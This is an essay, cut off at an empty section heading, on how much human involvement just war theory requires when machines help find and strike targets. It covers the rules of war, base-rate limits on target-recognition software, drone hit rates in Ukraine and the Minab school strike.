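# How Much Human Involvement in Targeting Just War Requires

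## Who decides in an attack, and what the rules of war require

Just war theory is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when a war is justified and how people may fight it. *Jus ad bellum* governs the decision to go to war, and *jus in bello* governs conduct once the fighting has begun. The two are separate, so a soldier can follow the rules while fighting for a bad cause or commit murder while fighting for a good one. The modern version of the theory goes back to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Leveringhaus points out in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022) that most of the argument about weapons that choose their own targets falls under *jus in bello*, because it concerns the use of force during a war.

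Weapons and software can now do much of the work of finding, choosing and striking a target. To judge how much of that work people in a just war may hand over before the killing becomes unjust, we need to know what the rules of war require of an attacker and how many separate decisions go into a single attack.

### The rules for conduct in war

The rules of war have both a moral and a legal form. They are worded most exactly in international humanitarian law, the treaties and customary law that bind armies. Philosophers freely borrow that wording, though an attack can be lawful and still be wrong. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting this law, sets out the main rules in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

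*Distinction* is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. An object counts as military if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front qualifies only while the army uses it that way. People are harder to classify. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the other side, but not if he means to profit from them himself, though a camera might record the same movements in both cases.

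Combatants can gain or lose protection from attack. The rules of war forbid attacking anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are surrendering or are defenceless through wounds or sickness, so a fighter who is a lawful target can become protected within seconds.

On Walzer's account, as Leveringhaus presents it, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because combatants are the human instruments of their state and have no moral claim against the enemy not to be killed. Non-combatants do have that claim. The account rests on the idea that people who take up arms threaten one another, while civilians threaten nobody. Philosophers call people *liable to attack* when, through their status or conduct, they have lost the right not to be attacked. A conscript may be liable in this sense without having done anything blameworthy.

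Some philosophers reject the account. A soldier who resists an invasion threatens only people who have no right to be there, and it is hard to see how that makes him lose his rights. These critics argue that liability to attack depends on responsibility for an *unjust* threat, which would make many soldiers on the just side immune and might make some civilians liable. Leveringhaus adopts Walzer's view for convenience and notes that many of the problems about machines also arise on the rival view. They are probably worse on that view, since a sensor can detect a uniform but not a person's responsibility for an injustice.

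Civilian immunity forbids attacking civilians on purpose but permits some attacks in which civilians die. Walzer relies here on the doctrine of double effect. He permits harm to civilians only if the attacker foresees it without intending it, does not use it as a means, keeps it in proportion to the good achieved and takes due care to avoid it. Leveringhaus illustrates the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm with two bombers. Tim bombs civilians to scare the enemy into surrender, while Tom bombs a munitions factory and kills people nearby. Tim's plan depends on killing civilians, whereas Tom's would work just as well if the neighbourhood were empty.

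Tom must still satisfy *proportionality*, meaning that the civilian harm he expects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. He must count indirect harm that he can reasonably foresee, but he may not count speculative advantages. Because he makes this comparison before the attack, a disproportionate attack is still disproportionate if by luck it kills nobody, and we cannot tell from the death toll alone whether an attacker obeyed the rule.

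*Necessity* forbids harm that the attacker does not need to inflict for a legitimate military purpose. If a less destructive attack would achieve the same purpose, the more destructive one is wrong, even if its side effects would have been proportionate. The law contains a narrow version of this idea, under which a commander who can choose between targets offering a similar advantage must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

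*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to make sure of all this. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, divides this duty into four tasks in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, classifies the target in law, and confirms that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. People easily forget the last task. Everyone may agree that mobile rocket launchers are military objects, but an attacker could still mistake an ice-cream van for one.

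### An attack in stages

In a planned attack, many people help narrow a large pool of possible targets down to a few. Sari's longer study, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), uses the targeting doctrine of NATO, the Western military alliance, to show that the common phrase "the decision to kill" is misleading because it implies a single decision.

Political leaders first decide which kinds of target may be attacked, and a commander issues guidance on what the operation should achieve. Analysts then find possible targets in the area and work out what each one is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Others check whether the intelligence is accurate and up to date. Each candidate goes through a formal legal review, and some end up on a no-strike list. Staff rank the rest against the commander's objectives to choose among them, and approved targets go on the list sent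 to the units that will carry out the attack. Before firing, the crew must obtain "positive identification", a last check that what they are about to hit is the approved target. They must also abort if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

When a target turns up unexpectedly, people do the same work in less time. Military writers call this sequence "find, fix, track, target, engage and assess", with small variations.

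People could in principle hand each of these tasks to a machine, and Sari finds some automation in every part of the cycle, though no existing system runs the whole of it. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora system reportedly compares telephone, image and location data, for example to confirm that a suspect's phone is at a particular address. The Israeli Harpy, a *loitering munition* (a flying bomb that circles while it looks for something to hit), operates much later in the cycle. People decide in advance that hostile radars are fair targets and load a library of their signals. The Harpy then searches for signals, compares them with the library, selects one radar and dives on it, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting.

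So a person can be involved in one stage of an attack and absent from the next, and some stages matter more morally than others. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observe that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified is much less troubling than one that finds the target and then passes the tracking to a person.

### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and the loop

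An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This follows the US Department of Defense's definition, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes as the most commonly cited. The ICRC adds that sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored *target profile*. The person who switches it on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

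The definition doesn't mention artificial intelligence. It covers landmines, and Lundgren and Wood complain that, read literally, it would even cover combat dogs. Britain formerly used a far stricter test, under which an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any system meets that test, so the Ministry of Defence could easily say that it had no autonomous weapons.

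The word "select" is also ambiguous. A commander who sends a weapon to look for tanks selects a category of target, and the weapon then selects a particular tank. Government experts meeting at the United Nations have struggled with the wording, and their *Rolling text* of December 2025 describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Morally, the choice of the particular target matters most, because an attack kills a particular person or destroys a particular vehicle with people inside it.

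A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human, who makes the formal decision. The software applies no force itself, so the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous just because it receives information from such software, as long as a human decides.

Writers commonly sort weapon systems by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the system can attack by itself, but someone watches and can override it. With the human *off* the loop (many authors write "out of"), nobody can approve or override its attacks after launch. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers the last two, so a weapon with an override switch can still be autonomous.

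The line between on the loop and out of the loop is blurry in practice. Many warships carry guns such as the Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) describes how an operator can switch such a gun to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive for a person to handle, and can switch it off again. By definition, that operator is on the loop. But the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes the Phalanx as out of the loop for practical purposes, because a person monitors and reacts far more slowly than the machine.

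A deeper problem with these labels is that they record a human's place in the process without recording how much the human understands. An officer in the loop may have only a name and a button in front of him. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall may have spent a day studying the ground and may know that no civilian has been near it for weeks. Under these labels the officer has more control than the commander, but it seems doubtful that his control is morally better. Enemark makes a related point in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, telling a British parliamentary committee that human control over violence can be illusory and that the presence of a human somewhere in the system does not guarantee against injustice.

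### Five attacks

Five imagined attacks help to keep the differences in view.

In **Gunner**, a gunner sees an enemy tank through his sight, recognises it and fires.

In **Artillery**, a crew shells map coordinates that an observer has passed on. The crew cannot see what is there.

In **Tank-search**, a commander launches a munition that cannot be recalled. It searches a bounded area for one hour and attacks anything that matches its profile of a tank.

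In **Person-search**, a commander launches a similar weapon, which also cannot be recalled, to spend two days searching a town for individual fighters.

In **Approval**, software labels a person an enemy fighter, an officer approves the strike in a few seconds, and a pilot bombs the target.

| Case | What picks the particular target | Last human decision before the strike | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|
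| Gunner | The gunner | Firing at a tank he can see | In the loop |
| Artillery | The observer and the commander | Firing at coordinates | In the loop |
| Tank-search | The munition | Launch, up to an hour earlier | Off the loop |
| Person-search | The weapon | Launch, up to two days earlier | Off the loop |
| Approval | The software proposes, the officer accepts | The pilot's release of the bomb | In the loop |

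Armies used artillery to kill people they could not see long before anyone worried about autonomy in weapons. Fighter pilots do this too. Horowitz mentions an American air-to-air missile that pilots usually fire beyond visual range, using radar data, and that few people consider ethically suspect. An objection to autonomous weapons that rests only on distance, or on the attacker not seeing the victim, would apply to artillery too.

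Tank-search is close to existing practice. The Harpy hunts radars in much the same way, within limits of time and area, and Enemark worries that nobody may be able to stop it when people unexpectedly come near its target. Person-search goes further than ordinary practice. The ICRC reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. However, activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts. Person-search differs from Tank-search in the kind of target, the surroundings and the length of the search. Someone who finds Person-search appalling but Tank-search tolerable still has to work out which of these differences explains their reaction.

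Approval involves no autonomous weapon under the standard definition, because a human decides and another human drops the bomb. Yet Sari notes that automated processes can reduce an operator's decision to mere confirmation, and an officer with only a few seconds to decide is likely to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

### Judging by outcomes and judging by agency

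Enemark divides the people who argue about such cases into the outcome-focused and the agency-focused. The outcome-focused judge an attack by its effects, above all by how many people it kills who were not liable to be killed. They value human involvement to the extent that it improves the results. Soldiers kill unlawfully out of rage, revenge or exhaustion, and if a machine would kill fewer civilians, a state arguably has a duty to use it. The agency-focused also care about who or what decides. Human agency here means the capacity to weigh moral reasons, act on them, and refrain from acting. A machine may detect the outline of a rifle, but on this view it does not judge who is carrying the rifle or why, so it cannot make a moral decision to fire, however accurately it aims.

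Neither camp is uniformly for or against autonomous weapons. Enemark describes an outcome-focused argument against them, in which machines might cause fewer unjust deaths in each incident but still do more harm overall if they speed up fighting until conflicts escalate beyond anyone's grasp. An agency-focused critic can condemn Approval, despite the two humans in it, if neither of them exercises any real judgement.

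Leveringhaus doubts that a machine could ever reliably tell combatants from non-combatants. If he is right, Person-search breaks the rule of distinction and both camps reject it, so the case can't be used to assess the worth of human agency. He therefore assumes, as a deliberate idealisation, that the weapon identifies its targets correctly. An outcome-focused judge then has few objections to Person-search apart from its wider effects on war. An agency-focused judge can still object that no human decided that this person should die. Tank-search is a harder case for the agency-focused judge, because a human did decide at launch to attack tanks in a particular place during a particular hour. That judge has to say whether a decision made in advance about a category of target is enough human agency for the deaths of the crew inside.

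## What precision does and does not show

Leveringhaus imagined an autonomous weapon that identifies its targets correctly, then asked what else might be wrong with it. Anyone who defends autonomous weapons by their results needs real weapons to come close to that accuracy. Defenders often cite the weapons' precision as evidence, but people use "precise" to mean three different things.

### Accuracy, identification and permissible targeting

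Precision in the engineer's sense is *accuracy*, which means that the weapon hits the point it was aimed at. *Identification* means being right about what is at that point. Just war theory requires *permissible targeting*, in which the attacker strikes only what he may strike, when he may strike it, and without excessive harm to nearby civilians. An engineer can measure accuracy on a firing range. Measuring identification requires finding out what was really there, and assessing permissibility also requires judging what the attack was worth.

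An American strike on the Iranian city of Minab appears to have been accurate but aimed at the wrong target. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school there on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to a military compound. Walls separated the two by about 2017, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. ABP Live's *'Targeting Error, Outdated Data'*, relaying The New York Times, reports that the military generated the coordinates from this outdated intelligence. On these accounts,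 a better guidance system would not have prevented the deaths.

The details come mostly from unnamed officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's inquiry had been all but complete for months and that senior officials wanted to delay publication. But the central explanation has not changed since March, when two sources gave it to Reuters for *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* notes that Washington denies this.

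Correct identification does not make an attack permissible. A camera may correctly recognise an enemy soldier who has just thrown down his rifle, or an enemy tank parked beside a full bus. The anti-radiation missile is a subtler case. It homes in on the strongest radio source within its search cone and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where the strongest source is civilian, it will destroy a civilian object while working as designed. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* calls this predictable misbehaviour. It blames the negligent user, and that seems right. But because the missile cannot generally make this distinction, even a perfect record of hitting radio sources is very weak evidence that its targets were military.

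### Hit rates in Ukraine

Much of the recent field data comes from Ukraine, and nearly all of it concerns accuracy. Both armies use small explosive drones that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Jamming often cuts the radio link during the last few hundred metres. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on to it, and software on the drone then tracks the image and steers the rest of the way.

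*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the drones, rather than from a controlled trial. The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap drones usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. If guided drones succeed equally often for all pilots, guidance makes an ordinary pilot several times more successful and a highly skilled one perhaps one and a half to two and a half times.

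The standard for a hit is also loose. Drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", within which the drone will probably strike the tank or trench somewhere, though not at its weakest point. This imprecision hardly matters in an open field but could matter a good deal in a street.

In this arrangement the human still identifies the target. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes the same division of labour in a module called the TFL-1, which can finish an attack without a data link after a human has chosen the target. These drones are therefore closer to Gunner than to Tank-search, and their success rates are little evidence of whether a machine can find the right target itself. Guidance may even make identification slightly worse. The pilot can lock on from a kilometre away or more, often over poor analogue video, and if jamming then breaks the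 link, he cannot call the drone off when a closer view would have shown his mistake. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, relaying Reuters, describes a pilot who struck what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and said he could never have reached it unaided. The guidance got the drone to the vehicle but made it no more certain that the vehicle was a Russian tank.

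Automatic target recognition takes over part of the work of identifying targets. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR whose software sorts what the camera sees into categories such as infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, and locks on from a kilometre away. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that identify military equipment from live video in the last phase of flight. The figures CSIS gives for recognition software are mostly distances: 300 metres in earlier versions, about a kilometre on average in combat now, and two kilometres in good conditions. It also gives ZIR's precision as roughly 90 centimetres. A moral assessment would need a different figure, the rate at which the software mistakes a civilian minivan for a military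 one. CSIS does say that decoys, camouflage, fog and dense towns all confuse recognition systems.

Official tallies don't include that number either. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, almost a third of them on enemy personnel, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Units earn points for each confirmed hit, so they have a strong reason to record successes and no obvious reason to look for mistakes.

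### A small error rate and a long list of civilians

Even a recogniser with a known and apparently low error rate can produce a list made up mostly of civilians. Suppose it scans a town of 10,000 people, of whom 200 are fighters. It flags 95% of the fighters, or 190 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 civilians, or 490 people. Of the 680 people flagged, only 28% are fighters.

The maker could honestly advertise this software as 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 people correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

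| Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 190 | about 10 | 95% |

The general formula is short. Let *b* be the share of fighters in the population (the *base rate*), *d* the share of fighters whom the software detects, and *f* the share of civilians whom it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who really are fighters is then

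*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When fighters are rare, *b* is small and the second term makes up most of the denominator. Detecting more of the fighters then barely raises precision. If the software flagged all 200 fighters, their share of the first list would rise only from 28% to 29%. Nearly all the improvement has to come from flagging fewer civilians.

Precision depends as much on the place as on the software. If an army uses the same program, with its 5% rate of false alarms, on a stretch of front where half the people are fighters, 95% of those it flags will be fighters. This is partly why Tank-search looks more tolerable than Person-search. On a battlefield that civilians have left, most large tracked vehicles are military, so a mediocre recogniser will do fairly well, while a much better one may do badly in a town, where most people are civilians.

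An army can check each flagged person again before it attacks. Suppose a second check again passes 95% of the fighters and 5% of the civilians. About 180 fighters and 25 civilians remain, and the share of fighters rises from 28% to 88%. But this works only if the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. An officer at Central Command, the American headquarters that ran the Iran campaign, for example, would have found the Minab school listed as a military facility however many times he checked the main targeting database.

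Readers also need to know what a published error rate is a percentage of. In the first row of the table, the software wrongly flags about 5% of civilians, and about 72% of the people it flags are civilians. Both figures describe the same performance. The same caution applies to the error rates that journalists have reported for Israeli targeting software.

### What a clean test record proves

Before relying on software said to wrongly flag only 0.1% of civilians, an army would have to establish that figure. Suppose testers try the software on 150 civilians who are representative of those it will be used on, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^150, which drops to 5% when *p* reaches about 2%. So the testers can conclude, at the conventional 95% confidence level, that the error rate is probably below about 2%, but not that it is close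 to zero.

In the imaginary town, an error rate of 2% would put 196 civilians on the list along with the 190 fighters. A record of no errors in 150 trials is therefore compatible with a list on which slightly more than half the people are civilians.

As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error show that the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. It takes about 300 clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A single mistake among the original 150 trials would raise the upper limit from 2% to just over 3%. Trial results also go out of date when the software changes, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. The old results apply to an updated model only to the extent that it behaves like the previous version.

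All of this assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield, which is hard to arrange. Three thousand pictures taken in one village on one sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than three thousand independent trials, because whatever confuses the software in one picture will probably confuse it in the others. In war, the enemy also controls many of the conditions and has good reason to choose ones that the testers left out.

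The HX-2, a loitering munition made by the German company Helsing, has had very different hit rates in tests and in Ukraine. At a German training area it reportedly hit with all 17 launches, according to leaked results relayed by the state-owned Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania it hit with 15 of 17, as UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* reports from Axios. That exercise was a fairly serious test, with standardised data collection under field conditions, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone*. In Ukraine it hit its target in 5 cases out of 14, according to a Ukrainian document submitted to the German defence ministry, which Die Welt obtained and Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises. Die Welt's journalists attributed most of the failures to the system itself, including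 unstable video and a limited ability to acquire targets, and only a few to Russian air defences.

Fourteen cases are so few that, taken alone, they fit a true hit rate anywhere between about 13% and 65%. But even 65% is well below the results on the ranges, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Helsing rejected many of Bloomberg's critical findings about front-line tests and told Bloomberg that test performance would "translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield", Kyiv Post reports. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a later state-made video in which soldiers of one Ukrainian brigade put their success rate at about 80%, although nobody seems to have checked their count. All these numbers could be correct, since different crews launched the drones in different conditions, but they all measure accuracy. Hitting a truck-sized target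 on a range 17 times out of 17 does not test whether a drone can tell an army truck from a farmer's.

### Reliable for whom, and where

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* generalizes from differences like these, arguing that it only makes sense to call a weapon reliable for a given task, in a given place, and in the hands of a given user. The article's simplest example is a rifle, where reliability means only that the rifle doesn't jam. It will jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. But a trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech may get better results in the desert than a novice gets in a laboratory. Predictability also depends on what the user knows. A dog may be easy for its owner to predict and impossible for a stranger, and an engineer can predict a complicated machine far better than a layman can.

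The article counts this in favour of autonomous weapons, since a weapon that performs poorly in one setting may still be usable in others, and a competent crew can work around its limitations. It suggests, for instance, that an autonomous system clearing an enemy trench, with tight limits on area and time, may need no human supervision, because an artillery crew shelling the same trench makes no further judgements between shells either.

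But if reliability depends on the user, armies have to supply users who understand the weapon, and one attraction of these systems is that they need less training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day. They probably can't learn in that time when the software mistakes one vehicle for another, though they can learn how to lock on to one. And if reliability depends on the place, we can infer very little about Person-search from a good record in Tank-search, even if an army uses much the same sensors and software for both.

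### More strikes, in more places

The number of people a campaign wrongfully kills is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of wrongful deaths per strike. A new weapon can change both, so total wrongful deaths can rise even when each strike is more precise. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and wrongfully kills one person for every five strikes, for a total of 20 deaths. It then buys weapons that halve the rate to one death for every ten strikes. If these weapons are so cheap and convenient that the army now carries out 400 strikes, it wrongfully kills 40 people, twice as many as before.

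In Ukraine, guidance has reduced the number of drones needed per target, but it has also spread to many more drones. According to CSIS, units with guided drones often need only one or two per target where they used to need eight or nine. That reduces the danger to people living nearby, because a drone that misses its target still comes down somewhere. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5%, which would mean about a million guided drones. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale use of guidance began on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. The roads behind a front presumably carry more civilian traffic than the front itself, so a vehicle that a pilot sees there is more likely to be civilian, even though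 the guidance is the same.

A higher total of civilian deaths is not necessarily unjust. The extra strikes may destroy more military targets or shorten a war that would have killed more people. They may also replace artillery fire that would have killed more civilians. But anyone who defends precise weapons by their results has to make that case for the whole campaign, and casualty figures per strike are not enough.

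Leveringhaus reports the hypothesis that precision weapons have encouraged reckless behaviour. Because commanders regard the weapons as precise, they use them in places where accidents are bound to happen, when holding back or using non-military means would have been more appropriate. His main example is the use of military-grade weapons over densely populated cities. The doctrine of double effect doesn't cover the resulting harm because it is neither intended nor foreseen in the particular case. Yet the people who order such attacks know the general risk and go ahead because they trust the technology. He thinks the problem is worse with autonomous weapons, since nobody can predict exactly what they will do, and asks what assurance anyone could give that an autonomous submarine will not mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel.

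Minab offers some support for this. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command placed too much confidence in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, and expected it to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. In March officials had told The New York Times that human error was the most likely cause, and the two accounts are compatible, because relying on software for a check that it does not perform is a human error. CNN's sources said that the targeting systems carried warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff working to reduce civilian harm.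 Central Command's team shrank from ten to one before officials restored a handful of posts.

However, the strike only partly fits the hypothesis. People seem to have put too much trust in the information about the target rather than in the accuracy of the missile. The naval facility next door was a high-priority target, and an air force with cruder bombs might also have attacked it and killed the same children. One strike can't show whether precise weapons lead armies to attack places they would otherwise have left alone. Finding out would require comparing whole campaigns to see which targets near civilians commanders accepted before and after they had the weapons, and how many people died.

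Defenders reply that recklessness is a fault in the person who orders the attack. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the rule of distinction mainly governs how people use weapons, so commanders should not use a weapon where its limitations make it unsuitable, but those limitations seldom justify banning it. Some anti-tank weapons detect heavy vehicles by sound or ground vibration and may strike construction or farm machinery by mistake. Using one where such machines are at work may break the rule, but Wood holds that it may be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is vital, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage.

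Leveringhaus reports that other defenders expect engineers to reduce the accidents in time, and add that human soldiers are unpredictable too. He answers that technologists must prove they can deliver this improvement, and that a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than any single soldier. Whether a machine need only do better than a human is a separate question, but scale matters to the arithmetic above because a fault in a recognition program is present in every copy of it, and so can affect many more attacks than one soldier's bad judgement.

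Wood describes the rule correctly but doesn't quite answer the hypothesis, which is a prediction about what armies will do once they have weapons they trust. A commander who knows and respects his weapon's limits will not be reckless, and Leveringhaus allows that using an autonomous weapon in an extremely remote place might not be reckless. The two disagree mostly about how often commanders will restrict these weapons to such places.

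## Following the rules of war without a human at the moment of attack

A commander who launches a weapon that picks its own targets has to make his judgments before launch. Even if he is as careful as Wood hopes, he cannot know then everything that the rules of war require an attacker to consider. How much this matters depends on the rule. He can settle some questions before launch, the weapon may be able to handle others as it attacks, and a few seem to need a person's judgment at the moment of attack.

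In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) thinks that most of the rules of war need a person to apply them, because applying them means understanding context and the meaning of what people do. He argues that it is hard to imagine a computer managing this without human-level general intelligence. But he concedes that the judgements are much easier in some kinds of fighting, and a lot depends on how many kinds of fighting that includes.

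### Distinction

An attacker has to identify what he sees and then decide whether he may attack it. Machines used to be bad at the first task. Sparrow wrote that a weapon designed to target armed men would have to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, using a moving sensor in all sorts of light, and he called such problems a formidable challenge.

Machines can now make some distinctions between military and civilian targets, though it was fair to doubt this in 2016. The Ukrainian recognition software that CSIS described, for example, sorts infantry from civilian cars and tanks. Testing is needed to show how often such software gets it wrong, and there is little published evidence on either side. Wood says that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, but the sources he cites for this date from 2016 and 2020. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls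 of Technophilic Reason*, point out that software still has trouble recognising human *actions*. Violent actions are especially difficult because there is too little footage to train on and different actions can look alike.

Better recognition would not settle who is a lawful target. Sparrow notes that a decommissioned tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on, that peacekeepers may be working near the enemy, and that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Even a perfect rifle detector would flag these men along with combatants.

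A commander can deal with some of this before launch. He can mark the playground tank on a map, since it does not move, and he can choose a setting where the problem rarely arises. Few civilians travel by submarine, and military equipment is fairly easy to tell from civilian equipment in air combat, in attacks on air defences and in fire against enemy artillery. Tanks also have distinctive outlines and heat signatures. Sparrow says it looks false that autonomous weapons could never make the distinction in such settings, and he allows that they might make it better than people. He therefore rejects the common charge that these weapons are inherently indiscriminate, though he expects them to fail against infantry or insurgents in cities for the foreseeable future.

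Wood thinks autonomous weapons could be used lawfully even where fighters wear no uniform. He suggests programming the weapon to treat each person as a civilian until it detects them taking part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a gun at friendly troops. It would miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by telephone and people who bury bombs, but the law already requires attackers to presume that anyone whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

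This proposal is clever because the machine only has to work out what somebody is doing, not who he is. It errs on the side of sparing people. But actions need interpreting too. A shopkeeper who points a gun at soldiers looting his shop is defending his property and arguably isn't taking part in the war, but from above he would be hard to tell apart from someone who is. The proposal also doesn't help with Person-search, in which the weapon hunts individual fighters whether or not they are fighting when it finds them.

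### The cleaner with the mop

Wood's boldest claim is that a weapon that mistakes civilians for soldiers may still be the right one to use. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city. Most of the people inside are soldiers, but between five and ten are civilians such as cleaners and secretaries. Destroying it is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker has two weapons available:

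- a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building and might damage the offices next door;
- a small armed drone, which recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. He expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it will sometimes take a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

In this case, Wood holds that the attacker must use the drone unless he needs to save it for something else. The duty of precaution requires him to choose the means that will harm civilians least.

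One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and so does not attack anybody. It carries out a process for the person who sent it, who is aiming at the command centre whichever weapon he uses. If sending the drone breaks the rule because the drone cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, then dropping the bomb breaks it too, since a bomb cannot tell them apart at all.

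This seems right about the command centre, where the cleaner is better off facing the drone. But the argument depends on the attack having a target like the command centre. The cleaner's death is incidental because a person has already identified the building as a military objective and directed the attack at it. Person-search has no such building, and the town cannot take its place, because a town is not a military objective and Additional Protocol I forbids bombarding separate military targets in a town as if they were one. The commander in Person-search is aiming at whoever fits the profile, so if the profile fits a cleaner, her death is not incidental to an attack on anything else. Wood's argument therefore supports letting a machine choose targets within something that a person has already judged to be a target, but gives much less support to letting it search for targets among civilians.

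### Proportionality and necessity

Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, and a machine might estimate the civilian harm quite well. It can count the people within range of the blast, including unarmed people and children, and may get a better view of them than an artillery crew would.

The military advantage is harder to estimate, because it depends on facts that a camera on the weapon can't show. Sparrow lists some of them: what destroying the target is meant to achieve, whether the attacker could achieve it another way, and whether he will get another chance. To answer these questions, someone has to understand how the forces stand, how the enemy will probably respond, and the politics of the war.

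The commander knows at least some of this, so before launch he could set a limit on civilian deaths based on the target's military value. But that limit goes out of date. Suppose an enemy column is about to cross a bridge at dawn, and the commander reasonably decides that destroying the bridge would justify a risk to three civilians. By noon the column has crossed. A weapon still using the dawn limit would kill three people for very little military gain. Relying on a judgement made in advance is safer when the delay is shorter and the military situation is more stable.

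If there are no civilians in the area, the comparison is easy. Sparrow accepts that in a confined area, particularly at sea or in the air, a commander might be able to guarantee in advance that destroying any military object there would be justified. He is rightly more hesitant about areas on land that civilians have been warned to leave, since old and sick people often can't.

Necessity raises a similar problem, because an attacker has to ask whether a less destructive attack would be enough. A munition with one warhead has few alternative ways to attack, so the commander mostly answers this question when he chooses the weapon. But the answer can change if the enemy abandons a position or a patrol gets close enough to take prisoners. Sparrow points out that an attack can be needlessly destructive even when no civilians are nearby, so keeping civilians off the battlefield doesn't solve the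 problem.

### Surrender and wounds

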